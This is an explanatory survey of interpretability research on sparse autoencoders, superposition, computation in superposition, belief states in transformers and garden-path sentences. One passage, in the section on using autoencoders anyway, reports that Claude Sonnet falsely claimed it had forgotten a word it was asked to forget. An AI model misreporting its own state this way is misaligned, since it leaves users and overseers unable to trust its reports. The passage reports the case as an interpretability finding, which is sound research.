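A method can support a causal claim without identifying the network's features. Shi and colleagues count the Sonnet steering results as causal evidence for the particular latents tested, but showing that those latents are the network's own features requires a different test. A latent's direction can steer the network because it partly aligns with a feature's direction. If the two have a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activation ten units along the latent's direction also moves it six units along the feature's.

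### Are the latents the network's own features?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them, even when superposition is certain. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in language, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered just 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all belonging to the most frequent features. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while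 another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

For real activations, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They trained both on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. In one restricted version, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In others, the decoder or encoder was frozen at random values.

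The handicapped autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on several standard evaluations. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a written description of a latent predicts where the latent is active, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a named concept from a single latent. On an editing test, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. This test copies latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

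These results undermine the evaluations more than the autoencoders. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves considerable room to learn, because the trained direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the start. With the decoder completely frozen, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. Concept detection scores hardly fell, and in one setting the frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

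Other comparisons show a clearer difference between trained and random. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and collaborators in which GPT-2 Small had to identify which of two named people receives something. Changing a few latents controlled the model's answer much less well when the decoder was frozen. They also describe work by Karvonen and collaborators on a model trained on chess moves, where each latent could be checked against the actual board. A simple rule rebuilt the board from the best autoencoders with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on a chess model with random weights. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the autoencoders had found much, but not all, of the accessible information about the board.

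Human judgement of what a direction means isn't a reliable test either. Shi and colleagues review a study of the language model BERT in which annotators looked at the sentences with the highest values along a direction. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates, 82% for random directions, and 14% for sentences picked at random.

Training an autoencoder twice on the same activations can also give different latents. How much they differ depends on the autoencoder and its training objective. In one comparison in the survey, 94% of an autoencoder's 3,072 latents had a close match in a second run. Gerasimov and collaborators found that latents that recur across runs carry most of the useful information. The others mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but together they occupy similar subspaces from run to run, so different runs may be dividing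 the same information along different axes.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger autoencoder often splits one latent into several more specific ones. In Sonnet, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest autoencoder became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The model may represent eleven separate things about the city, but splitting can also lower the training loss when there are no more features to find. Shi and colleagues report a case with only two true features in which a randomly constructed autoencoder with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best one with two.

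In absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent already represents the concept there. Suppose a network stores "begins with S" along $s$ and the word "short" along $t$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "short" is $s + t$. If an autoencoder has one latent for each direction, both activate, and the sum in the sparsity penalty is 2. If the second latent has the direction $s + t$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the sum falls to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good, so training favours this second arrangement, in which the "begins with S" latent does not activate on "short".

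Chanin and collaborators found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that detected words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Removing the latent for "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

The same applies whenever two features often occur together. French legal text can be represented with one active latent instead of separate ones for French and for legal text. A layer that stored every feature at right angles to the others could therefore yield more meaningful latents than it has dimensions, because common combinations would get their own latents. This weakens the simplest argument for superposition in language models, which relies on the number of latents.

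### What the autoencoder leaves out

The reconstructions left out up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Wider autoencoders leave out less, but this improvement may eventually stop. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and collaborators fitted to autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, the unexplained share levels off at about 19% as latents are added, though this figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested.

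Some of the missing part may be rare features, and some may not be sparse. A method that looks for a few active directions would fail to capture the non-sparse part however long it trained. The sparsity penalty also makes active latents too weak. Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Engels and collaborators found the days of the week arranged in a circle in some models, which an autoencoder can only approximate with several latents, each covering part of the circle.

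Variance is a poor guide to how much the omission matters. The survey describes an experiment by Gurnee and collaborators that split vectors for various concepts into a small component, typically holding 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small component between two concepts brought the second concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

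Substitution is a more direct test, and autoencoders only partly succeed at it. Marks and collaborators severely disrupted the model when they removed the unexplained remainder from its residual stream. Later work at Anthropic traces how latents in different layers affect one another, and keeps the remainder as separate error terms so that the result matches the original model. In one 18-layer model, 39% of the measured influence passed through those error terms. The researchers judged that the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so at best these results explain selected cases.

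### The case for using them anyway

An autoencoder can be useful even if it hasn't found the network's own features. Templeton and colleagues point out that training takes a lot of compute but happens only once, and a few prompts are then often enough to find a relevant latent. An autoencoder can also turn up something nobody had thought to look for. When Sonnet was asked to forget a word and falsely wrote that it had, they noticed an active latent for internal conflict. When they increased that latent's activation, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget.

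Marks and collaborators give a stronger example because their experiment has a control. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from the activations of a small model, Pythia-70M, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read descriptions of the 67 latents that most affected the classifier and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing the same number of random latents left it at 24.4%. The latents only had to separate gender from profession to produce this result.

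When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods usually outperform autoencoders. Wu and collaborators scored steering methods from 0 to 2, and autoencoder latents averaged 0.165 while prompting averaged 0.894. Better ways of choosing latents have since narrowed that gap but not closed it. Logistic regression was better on average at detecting known concepts, even with scarce or mislabelled data. The strongest case for autoencoders is therefore exploration, where the concepts are not known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not as an argument against using them.

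### Measuring superposition, and the link to attacks

In December 2025, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to measure how much superposition a trained network uses. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer with $N$ neurons and compute the share $p_i$ of the total activity that belongs to each latent. From the entropy of these shares, in nats, they get a number of effective features $F$ and divide it by the number of neurons:

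$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four equally active latents give $F = 4$, so $\psi$ is 2 in a layer of two neurons. If one latent has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, $F$ drops to about 2.6 and $\psi$ to 1.3. Values of $\psi$ above 1 are interpreted as superposition.

In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94. In small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, $\psi$ stayed at or below 1. In Pythia-70M, $\psi$ peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined.

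However, the measure depends on the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's faults affect it. If every latent split into two equally active halves, $F$ would double with no change in the network. $F$ can also be too low. Two features with 99% and 1% of the activity give an $F$ of only 1.06, although storing both without interference takes two dimensions. The measure is more useful for comparing similar networks than for deciding whether a particular network uses superposition.

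Bereska and colleagues tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, as it did in the toy models. If it does, adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, this happened only when the task was hard or the network was small. In networks with spare capacity trained on simple tasks, adversarial training could increase the number of effective features while making the network more robust.

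Having more features per neuron doesn't always make a network easier to attack. Overlap could still make networks vulnerable, because training might add features while arranging their directions so that small changes no longer add up. Shi and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Stevinson and collaborators in which the overlaps predicted the attacks. Stevinson's team trained synthetic classifiers with fewer dimensions than classes, and successful attacks closely followed the direction calculated from the overlaps. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. It remains unknown how much of the vulnerability of large language models comes from superposition.

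### What is established about storage

Overlap is certain at a language model's input and output. Gemma-2-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens but only 2,304 dimensions, so its token directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If "this token is *bank*" counts as a feature, the model stores far more features than it has dimensions and still distinguishes them well enough to predict text.

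It is well established that many concepts have detectable directions in the middle layers, and that changing some of these directions changes the output as expected. There are very plausibly more such concepts than dimensions, given how much a model like Sonnet can distinguish. But none of these studies shows that a single middle layer has more separate features than dimensions, with each feature confirmed as the network's own. Templeton and colleagues, whose method assumes superposition, call it a useful theory that "still isn't that tested". There are still only hypotheses about how language models arrange the overlapping directions and whether they give common concepts more room, as the toy networks do.

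## What happens to the overlap between features as the network computes?

Overlapping features mostly stay overlapping while the network computes. When a layer reads one feature, it can suppress interference from the others in its own reading, but those features remain in the residual stream for later layers. In the French contract example, a layer can respond to the French feature and add its result to the stream without removing the legal-text feature, so a later layer can still read legal text from the same vector.

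Suppression is harder when a layer computes new features from the stored ones than when it only reads them back. In computation in superposition, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among the functions.

### Recognising athletes with shared neurons

A small hand-built network decides whether a first and last name together belong to a famous athlete. Its input has one entry for each of eight first names and eight last names. The eight athletes share six neurons instead of using one each. Each neuron covers four athletes, and each athlete has a different set of three neurons. For example, Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5, and Michael Jordan has 4, 5 and 6.

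Each neuron counts how many of its names are present, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 for one name and 1 for two. The network adds up the six outputs and subtracts 2.5, and a positive score means "famous".

| Names in the input | Outputs of neurons 1 to 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton, Manning | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Peyton, Ruth | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| Babe, Jordan | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.5 |

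Neurons 1 and 3 give false positives for "Peyton Ruth" because each covers both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth. But of the two, neuron 5 covers only Manning and neuron 2 covers only Ruth, so both stay at 0 and the total of 2 is below the threshold. The vote classifies every pair correctly even though no single neuron can identify an athlete. Doubling the number of athletes takes only two more neurons and a higher threshold, so 12 neurons are enough for 64 athletes.

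A trained network of the same size only partly used this vote, and some of its neurons used a trick that involves no superposition. If Peyton counts as +2, Manning as −2 and Ruth as −1, then "Peyton Manning" adds up to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" to 1. Two neurons that detect any total other than 0 can reject the wrong pairs for any number of athletes, as long as no two athletes share a name. Because every correct pair adds up to 0, the total doesn't identify the athlete. The trick also shows that handling more facts than there are neurons doesn't prove that a network computes in superposition.

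In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues use a similar vote to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is 1 only when both are active. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Their network instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and computes each pair's AND by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other active features make some of these neurons respond wrongly, but averaging dilutes the error if few features are active. When the input features overlap, the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square root of the number of features.

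This result describes growth for very large networks and isn't a practical design. Shi and colleagues note that even in the easier version, where the inputs don't overlap, one logarithmic factor in the width is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also proved that wide enough networks with random weights make all these ANDs readable. A probe can therefore find a combination of features that the network never uses.

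### Computing takes more width than storing

A layer can store exponentially many features, but Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes much more width if one architecture must be able to compute every task in a family.

In one such family, each task is an ordered list of ANDs, and the weights have to specify which AND goes to which output. A million ANDs can go in $10^6!$ different orders, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(10^6!)$ bits, or about 18.5 million. If the network has a single square weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, it needs about 2.3 million weights and therefore a width of about 1,500. Storing the million outputs takes only some multiple of $\log_2 10^6$, which is about 20. In general, for $m'$ outputs and a fixed number of layers, the required width is at least of order

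$$\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

The bound has the same form when the network may make mistakes on a fixed fraction of a suitable set of inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound. Its width is of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, and it makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. Sharing neurons therefore still greatly reduces the number of neurons needed, but the number of computed features grows roughly with the square of the width, not exponentially.

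The bound doesn't limit a network that computes only one function. Hänni and colleagues always use the same task, a list of all pairs, and their network computes it with less width than the bound would require. A trained language model also computes one function, so the bound is more informative about what an architecture could learn than about how many features a given model computes.

### Did the "compressed computation" network compute in superposition?

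It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The simple solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, as if it were computing more than 50 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

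Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, where they overlapped slightly. The stream carried this overlap to the output, so small amounts of the other inputs leaked into each answer. This is equivalent to training the neurons, without a residual stream, on the target

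$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the correction needed for the leaks. With $M$ set to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further without the mixing. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. This is strong evidence that the mixing mattered, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs. A hand-built solution based on $M$ reproduced the pattern but not the full advantage, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

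*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) presents evidence for the other side, using a version of the network without the residual connection and therefore without the mixing. This network still computed half the ReLUs and ignored the others when trained on squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than that of the simple solution.

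The fourth power favours sharing because it penalises large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Suppose a network can either compute one of two outputs perfectly and leave an error of 1 on the other, or compute both with an error of $e$. Sharing gives a lower loss under squared error when $2e^2 < 1$, which means $e$ is below 0.71. Under the fourth power, the condition is $2e^4 < 1$, which means $e$ is below 0.84.

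The new network resembled the athlete example. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another, the largest output was always the second input's, so the set of neurons identified the input. Active inputs still interfered with the outputs of inactive ones, and the network limited this interference by shrinking all its outputs to about 81% of the correct value on average.

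These findings don't contradict each other because they concern different networks. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is closer to researchers correcting their earlier work than to a disagreement between rival groups. The original network probably didn't compute in superposition, and the modified one very likely does. Language models aren't trained on either of these losses, so the result shows that training can produce a network that computes in superposition, but not that it does so in language models.

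### Signs of suppression in language models

If language models compute in superposition, their later layers should respond to real features but not to small amounts of interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They found that small changes to the residual stream in an early layer of six language models had almost no effect near the last layer.

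They then compared changes along one candidate feature direction, such as wealth or gender, with changes along a mixture of two. They fitted the response to a change $v$ with

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|\hat{f}_i \cdot v|^p\Big)$$

where $\hat{f}_i$ are the candidate directions, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each, and $F$ converts the sum into a response. If $p$ is 2, an even mixture of two directions is as effective as either one alone, after adjusting for their sensitivities. If $p$ is above 2, the mixture is weaker, which is what a network that suppresses interference should show.

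In Gemma-2-9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions computed from pairs of contrasting sentences and 2.19 for sparse autoencoder latents, compared with 2.02 for random directions. The difference is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture of two directions must be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a change along one direction, or about 5% larger, to have the same effect. The true difference may be larger, because the candidate directions only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

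The authors consider other explanations, such as a general tendency to pull unusual states back towards familiar ones. In a preliminary search, they also found directions with a high $p$ that didn't otherwise behave like features. The result is consistent with computation in superposition but doesn't establish it.

The same paper has a simple demonstration of two features passing through the layers together. The researchers pushed Gemma's state at layer 2 towards both "poverty" and "female", then had the model continue the sentence "The other day I met someone who". The sample continuation described a homeless woman who slept on the street, so both features still affected the output dozens of layers later. This is a single example with an artificial push, but it is the opposite of what we'd expect if the layers kept only one of the overlapping features.

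### When suppression fails

Suppression fails when too many features are active at once. Suppose the athlete network receives the names Babe, Peyton and Jordan. Neurons 1 and 3 each count Babe and Peyton, and neuron 5 counts Peyton and Jordan. All three output 1 and the others output 0, which is the same pattern as for Peyton Manning. The network therefore gives the same score, 0.5, and classifies the input as famous, although no two of these names belong to the same athlete. Later layers that receive only these six outputs can't detect the mistake. More generally, Elhage and colleagues explain that when too many features are active, more than one set of features can explain the same vector.

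When features have random directions, the typical interference in one reading grows with the square root of the number of active features. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.07 for 20 active features, as in the earlier example. For 1,000 it is about 0.49, which makes many absent features look half present.

Errors can also occur in groups. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a layer that computes ANDs by adding two feature readings and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold such as 1.5. If an absent feature reads 0.6, its sum with almost any active feature is about 1.6, so with 20 active features, that one bad reading produces about 20 false ANDs. A layer can therefore make no errors on nearly every input and still make a substantial number on average. With 20 of a million features active and a threshold of 1.5, the paper's approximate formulas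 imply that the layer needs about 4,700 dimensions to get all the ANDs right on nearly every input, and about 5,400 for the average number of errors to become negligible.

Correlated features are a problem because their small overlaps no longer cancel. If 20 features that usually occur together all overlap with another feature by 0.016 with the same sign, the interference is about 0.31 instead of 0.07, and it recurs whenever those features occur together. The output then contains a feature that isn't in the text. The opposite pairs in the toy models instead lose both features.

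Small errors can also build up over layers. An AND neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1.02 when both inputs are 1.01. If one input is 1.01 and the other is 0.01 when it should be 0, the neuron outputs 0.02 instead of 0. The error doubles at each layer in this worst case, so after six layers an AND that should output 0 outputs 0.64, which would count as true under a threshold of one half.

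Hänni and colleagues prevent this by placing a correction layer after each computing layer, which pushes readings back towards 0 or 1. A simple rounding function could set everything below 0.25 to 0 and everything above 0.75 to 1, so that 0.02 becomes 0 and 1.02 becomes 1. Their correction layer does something similar for many overlapping features at once. It works only while the errors are still small and the number of features is within a limit that grows roughly as the width to the power 1.5. The corrected features still overlap, and all the active ones continue to the next layer.

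### Does depth collapse superposition into one meaning?

Bereska and colleagues measured a decline in effective features over the later layers of Pythia-70M. They counted those features over many pieces of text, so the decline means that the later layers spread their activity over fewer features across all those texts. It doesn't show that any one text has been reduced to a single feature, or that each layer removes some overlapping meanings until one is left.

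Overlap can't disappear by the last layer anyway, because the token directions at the output overlap too.

The idea of a collapse confuses feature superposition with superposition of alternatives. One candidate for the next token can gain probability over the layers while many features remain active. In a French rental contract, for example, a model might put nearly all its probability on "locataire" ("tenant"), but to reach that prediction it has to use both the language and the type of document.

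## Does a model keep several readings of an ambiguous text open?

The small language models that researchers have examined most closely encode two readings of a temporarily ambiguous sentence at once. A model needs both to predict well, because a reading that seems unlikely now may turn out to be right.

### What an ideal predictor would do

Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins, with equal chances, and flips it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.3. After one head, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin is A:

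$$P(A \mid \text{heads}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

After a second head it is 0.88. These probabilities, 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B, are the predictor's belief state.

More flips can identify the coin, since processing the same flips again adds no evidence. A predictor that counted the first head twice would overconfidently put the probability of A at 0.88 after a single flip. New evidence can also make the predictor less certain. After one head and one tail, the probability of A is 0.43.

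To predict the next flip, the ideal predictor averages the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by the probability it assigns to each coin. After two heads, this gives 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74. It never has to choose a coin. The table compares it with a predictor that settles on coin A after two heads, and with one that treats all flips as coming from a single coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

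| Predicted chance of heads | Before any flip | After two heads | After two heads and four tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both coins open | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Drops coin B after two heads | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never represents two coins | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All three start with the same prediction, so a spread-out prediction isn't evidence that a model represents two alternatives. After two heads, a predictor that keeps coin B and one that drops it still make similar predictions. Their predictions differ greatly only when later evidence counts against coin A. A predictor that has given coin B a probability of zero can't recover, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the likelihood of the new evidence.

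A model given an ambiguous sentence can likewise keep both readings, drop one too early, or never represent the second.

### Belief states in small transformers

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer trained only to predict the next token forms belief states. The main example is a process with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

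An ideal predictor gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 after the letter A, and 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 after AB. The process may have moved to the second state, or it may still be in the first and have emitted an unusual letter. Because the hidden state keeps changing, the probabilities never settle permanently.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty in one possibility. If we plot the belief after every possible sequence of letters, the points form a fractal. Each letter changes the current belief by one of three fixed transformations, and repeating these transformations reproduces the pattern at smaller and smaller scales.

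The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, and it never received the hidden states. Shai and colleagues recorded the final residual stream vector $a$ for each input and fitted a linear map to the ideal belief state $b$:

$$b \approx Wa + c$$

This map recovered the fractal from the network's activations. A flexible enough map might find such a pattern in any activations, so the researchers fitted it on only 20% of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, so it didn't come from the architecture or the random starting weights.

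In this process, belief states and next-letter probabilities contain the same information, so the transformer might have represented only the latter. A second process separates the two. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but predicting the third bit requires both.

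The transformer kept such distinctions. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between ideal belief states (an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). The full belief state was present only in the layers combined. Similarly, the two readings of "She walked to the bank" may not lead to different predictions until the next sentence.

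These processes had at most five hidden states. The experiments showed that belief states are present, but not how the transformer computes them. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a single-layer transformer does this. Bayes' rule updates a belief one letter at a time, whereas attention processes all the earlier positions at once. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each letter, with smaller corrections for letters further back.

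For the sequence AB in the process above, their formula gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, which can't be probabilities because one is negative. In the trained transformer, the states after attention formed a fractal that differed from the ideal one, and the MLP then transformed it into a close match. A network may therefore need several steps to compute what its input already implies. A change in its belief between layers can be part of an unfinished calculation rather than a choice between alternatives.

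### Belief states in large language models

The most direct test on large models so far comes from *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters, with sequences such as "F Q V F Q", produced by 40 hidden processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study and didn't train the models on any of them. To predict the letters well, a model had to infer the process from the prompt and then track its hidden state.

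Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Probes trained on shuffled or random beliefs failed almost completely.

A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence here than it seems, because for most processes, probes also recovered much of the belief from simplified sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Stronger evidence comes from two of the four families of processes, where a model's activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-letter probabilities did. These models therefore encoded information about the hidden state that predicting the next letter didn't require.

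Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief encoded at the last ten positions with one from another sequence. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's output shifted to the prediction that fits the inserted belief. Inserting random beliefs didn't produce this shift. It remains open whether the information beyond what the next letter requires affects later predictions, as a reading held in reserve would have to. Most of the models could predict the processes well, so the results may not extend to harder ones.

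*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language than strings of letters. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while a hidden variable pushed its activations along one of eight directions. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained from scratch on this text encoded the ideal belief about the variable with an $R^2$ of 0.49. A control model reached 0.41 on the same text, although it was trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven values.

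Much of the 0.49 can therefore come from recognising the current direction in recent words, but the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model had learned how the variable moves. This difference disappeared in the part of each document before the variable first changed, where knowing the ring does not help.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) tracked a language model's judgements of emotion and genre through whole stories. After each sentence, they had the model rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone. This is a form of belief updating on ordinary text, but the ratings don't have to compete as two readings of "bank" do, because a story can be both sad and frightening.

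### Two readings of a garden-path sentence

"The girl fed the lamb remained calm" is a garden-path sentence, one that first leads readers to the wrong interpretation. Most people initially think the girl fed the lamb. The word "remained" rules this out, and the sentence means that the girl who was fed the lamb remained calm.

Researchers have long measured the effect of such a word on language models by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the word. If a model keeps several readings open, that probability is an average over them:

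$$p(\text{word}) = \sum_r p(r)\, p(\text{word} \mid r)$$

Suppose the model gives the correct reading a probability of 0.1, and "remained" has a probability of 0.2 under that reading and 0.0001 under the wrong one. The word's overall probability is then about 0.02, a surprisal of 5.6 bits, and seeing it raises the probability of the correct reading from 0.1 to more than 0.99. If the model had dropped the correct reading, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

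In *RNNs as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2018), Futrell and colleagues used surprisal to study recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. They found that these networks track the structure of an unfinished sentence, though not always as people do. In *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022), Jurayj and colleagues examined the model's internal states and found signs of ambiguity that surprisal did not show.

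Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the specific readings a model represents, which can't be identified from surprisal or a general change in internal states. They used 72 sentences, 24 for each of three structures.

| Ambiguous beginning | Garden-path reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | The politician signed the bill | The politician signed something, and "the bill" starts the main clause |
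| The guitarist knew the song | The guitarist was familiar with the song | The guitarist knew that the song had some property |
| The woman brought the mail | The woman delivered the mail | Somebody brought the mail to the woman |

They compared the probability of a punctuation mark with that of "was" as a rough measure of which reading a model favoured. A comma after "After the politician signed the bill" fits the garden-path reading, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. The other two structures used a full stop instead of a comma. Each sentence also had two unambiguous versions. Replacing "signed" with "rejected" allows only the garden-path reading, and "arrived" allows only the other.

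Pythia-70M gave more probability to the continuation that fit each unambiguous version. For the ambiguous versions, it gave more probability to the garden-path continuation in the politician and woman sentences, and to "was" in the guitarist sentences. It gave little probability to either continuation in the woman sentences, so Hanna and Mueller left those sentences out of the later analyses.

A model can give probability to both continuations without representing both readings, so they then used sparse autoencoders to search Pythia for latents whose removal would most change its preference between continuations. Many in the early layers responded to single words, including "the", which does not obviously favour either reading. In the later layers, some responded to grammatical roles. One was active on objects, such as "the song" in the garden-path reading. Another was active on subjects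 of embedded clauses, such as "the song" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long".

In at least some of the ambiguous sentences, latents for both readings must have been active together. For each structure, more than half of the latents for each reading were active on average. If each sentence had activated latents for only one reading, the two averages could have added up to at most 100%.

Interventions confirmed that these latents affect the output. In the politician sentences, the researchers switched off the object latents at "bill", set the subject latents to a high value, and moved the signal for the end of a clause from "bill" back to "signed". Pythia's more likely continuation changed from the comma to "was". In the guitarist sentences, the opposite change made the garden-path continuation the more likely one. Altering the same number of random latents had no effect, and the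 results held on a larger set of nearly 16,000 sentences.

A separate test used probes trained to detect grammatical relations between words. The probes gave moderate probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. The probes don't rely on the autoencoders' latents, so the two readings are less likely to be a product of how the autoencoders divide up the activations.

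This is good evidence that both readings are present and can affect the output, but the latents don't explain the whole mechanism. The latents Hanna and Mueller selected reproduced only 20% of the model's preference in the guitarist sentences and overshot it by a factor of about 3.5 in the politician sentences. The results also depend on how the representations are decomposed. *Priors in Time* (2025) compared representations of garden-path and control sentences and found that similarities between sparse autoencoder codes changed sharply with the type of sentence, while a component that its method predicts from earlier context hardly changed.

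### Dropping the correct reading too early

Ordinary language models have no setting for how many readings to keep, so *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) used models that build explicit grammatical analyses, called parses, as they predict each word. The researchers kept only the $k$ most probable parses after each word and varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000.

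When the program kept 2 to 10 parses, it often dropped the correct reading of a garden-path sentence before the word that would have confirmed it, which raised that word's surprisal. The garden-path effect was smallest with only one parse, because the program's parses were so poor that it had just as much trouble with unambiguous versions of the sentences. Even with 1,000 parses, it was common for all of them to follow the garden path, since many parses differ only in details unrelated to the ambiguity.

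Timkey and colleagues wanted to explain why people have so much more trouble with these sentences than language models do. They review an earlier experiment by Huang and collaborators, in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the critical words in sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb. GPT-2's surprisal on those words rose by only about 4 bits. At about 2 milliseconds per bit, the rate in ordinary sentences, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds. One possible reason was that people keep fewer readings open than models do.

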